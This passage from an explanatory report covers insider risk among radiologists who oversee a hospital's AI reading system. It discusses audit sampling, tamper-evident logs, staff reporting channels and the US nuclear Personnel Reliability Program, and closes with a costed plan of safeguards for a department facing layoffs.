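Checking a random 1% of readings has a 1% chance of catching a single false one, about a 10% chance of catching at least one of ten, and a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred. Sampling is therefore good at finding habitual neglect, but it will nearly always miss an overseer who sells one decision.

Rotation also helps because a new partner may notice something that the old one had stopped questioning. But too much rotation wastes expertise, because a radiologist who has looked at one system's mistakes for two years knows how to recognize them.

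All of this depends on reliable records. Software can make tampering with a log detectable by giving each entry a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's code. If somebody changes an old entry, the codes no longer match from that point on. A person who controls the entire log could recalculate every code, so the hospital should regularly send the latest code to another department. The codes can't show whether a radiologist lied when she made an entry.

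Finally, staff should have an easy way to report an approach, as the Tesla employee did, because staff in MITRE's test did not report most of the simulated approaches. Employers can offer one telephone number, a quick reply and a promise not to punish false alarms with very little effort. The promise should also cover anyone who has already answered a fake recruiter or accepted a small payment. Otherwise the outsider can use that person's fear of discovery to ask for more.

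### Nuclear reliability programmes

The American armed forces combine these methods for people who work with nuclear weapons. Before assigning someone, officials in the Personnel Reliability Program check the person's security clearance, medical records and past conduct. Supervisors and colleagues must then report anything that might affect the person's reliability, and the person must report their own problems. Commanders can suspend or remove people from nuclear duties. Under a separate two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon.

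Continuing to check staff after hiring makes sense because, as Martin and Mercer observe, most known insiders turn against their organisation after joining it. A check at hiring can't detect intentions that staff form later.

In 1977 the Defense Department removed 4,973 of the 118,988 people in the programme, or 4.2%. It recorded these reasons:

| Reason | People removed | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|
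| Drug abuse | 1,365 | 27% |
| Physical, mental or character problems | 1,289 | 26% |
| Contempt for the law | 885 | 18% |
| Negligence | 828 | 17% |
| Serious convictions | 350 | 7% |
| Alcohol abuse | 256 | 5% |

A third of the removals were for drugs or alcohol, which threaten an overseer's self-control more than her loyalty. The categories include neither grievances nor contact with outsiders. The figures also don't measure how many attacks the programme prevented. If one in 10,000 of these people would have helped an attacker (an invented rate), that would be about 12 people. Even if the programme had caught them all, they would have made up only about one in 400 removals. The other removals may still have been good decisions, since a drunk guard is dangerous even if he is loyal.

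The programme has failed in ways that matter for overseers. In January 2014 the Air Force said that 92 of the roughly 190 launch officers at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, were implicated in cheating on monthly tests or knowing about it. Investigators found the cheating by chance while looking into drug use. A score of 90% was enough to pass, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted. A system that relies on colleagues to report one another works badly when half of them share the secret, and a common grievance could have the same effect on a team of overseers. The Air Force treated the problem partly as one of working conditions, later making the tests pass-or-fail and offering launch officers extra pay.

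Two years later, investigators uncovered a group of airmen using LSD at F. E. Warren, a missile base in Wyoming, and the Air Force disciplined 14 people. Civilian vetting can fail too. In August 2014 someone, apparently an insider, drained the oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium. The reactor stayed shut for more than four months, and the authorities have not publicly identified a culprit or a motive.

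A hospital can't simply copy the military programme. At the 1977 rate, a team of ten would lose someone about every two and a half years, so it would need a trained replacement. Few employers are allowed to demand medical records as freely as the military, and a radiologist who expects to lose her job for seeing a psychiatrist has good reason to avoid treatment. The best part to borrow is temporary suspension without blame or loss of pay. An exhausted or threatened overseer could then step aside, and her colleagues could suggest it without fear of ending her career.

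### A plan for ten overseers facing layoffs

Suppose the hospital has ten radiologists, each paid $400,000 a year, and plans to lay off two because its AI system now does part of the reading. The ten read 50,000 scans a year in total. About 500 times a year, one of them marks as routine a scan that the system marked urgent. Reading a scan takes six minutes, and an hour of a radiologist's time costs $200. These figures and the prices in the table are invented, but they show roughly which measures are expensive.

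| Measure | Cost in the first year | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-minute meeting to explain the layoffs and answer questions | $3,000 | Staff may understand the decision and still resent it |
| Three months' pay for the two who leave, with no ban on criticising the hospital | $200,000 | They still know how the checks work |
| Closing their accounts after their last shift and changing shared passwords | $500 | A forgotten account |
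| Sending 10,000 scans to an outside service, so that nobody's workload rises | $400,000 | The hospital depends on readers it doesn't manage |
| A contact outside the department for complaints and reports of approaches | $15,000 | Staff may not use it, and it is easy to guess who did |
| A second approval before an urgent scan becomes routine | $10,000 | Two people who collude, are under threat or sign without looking |
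| Random choice of the reader and the second approver | $5,000 | An outsider who doesn't mind which scan is affected |
| Rereading 500 scans on which the radiologist accepted the AI system's result | $10,000 | A single false reading will probably go unnoticed |
| A tamper-evident log, with its codes kept by another department | $5,000 | False information entered at the start |

The plan costs $648,500 in the first year, which leaves about $150,000 of the $800,000 the hospital expected to save. In later years the hospital would save about $365,000 a year, because the severance pay and set-up costs don't recur. Nearly two thirds of the first-year cost goes to keeping the workload steady. Without the outside service, each of the remaining eight radiologists would have to read 6,250 scans a year instead of 5,000.

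The hospital should introduce the second approval and the new log well before the layoffs, apply both to the head of department too, and keep them afterwards. If it introduces them in the same week as the layoffs, the radiologists will reasonably conclude that it expects them to retaliate. Any radiologist should still be able to stop the AI system without a second approval.

The head of department should explain how the hospital chose the two people and whether it expects more layoffs. If nobody knows whether there will be more, it is better to say so than to promise that jobs are safe. A broken promise would give the eight remaining staff, who will still have access, a grievance of their own.

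If the hospital can't afford everything, it should start with the closed accounts, the outside contact, the second approval, random assignment, rereading and the log. These cost about $45,000 in total and don't require managers to guess who is angry. But they do little to help a tired radiologist who has 25% more scans to read. Her honest mistakes could easily harm more patients than an outsider's bribe, so the hospital should count them before deciding how much the layoffs will save.
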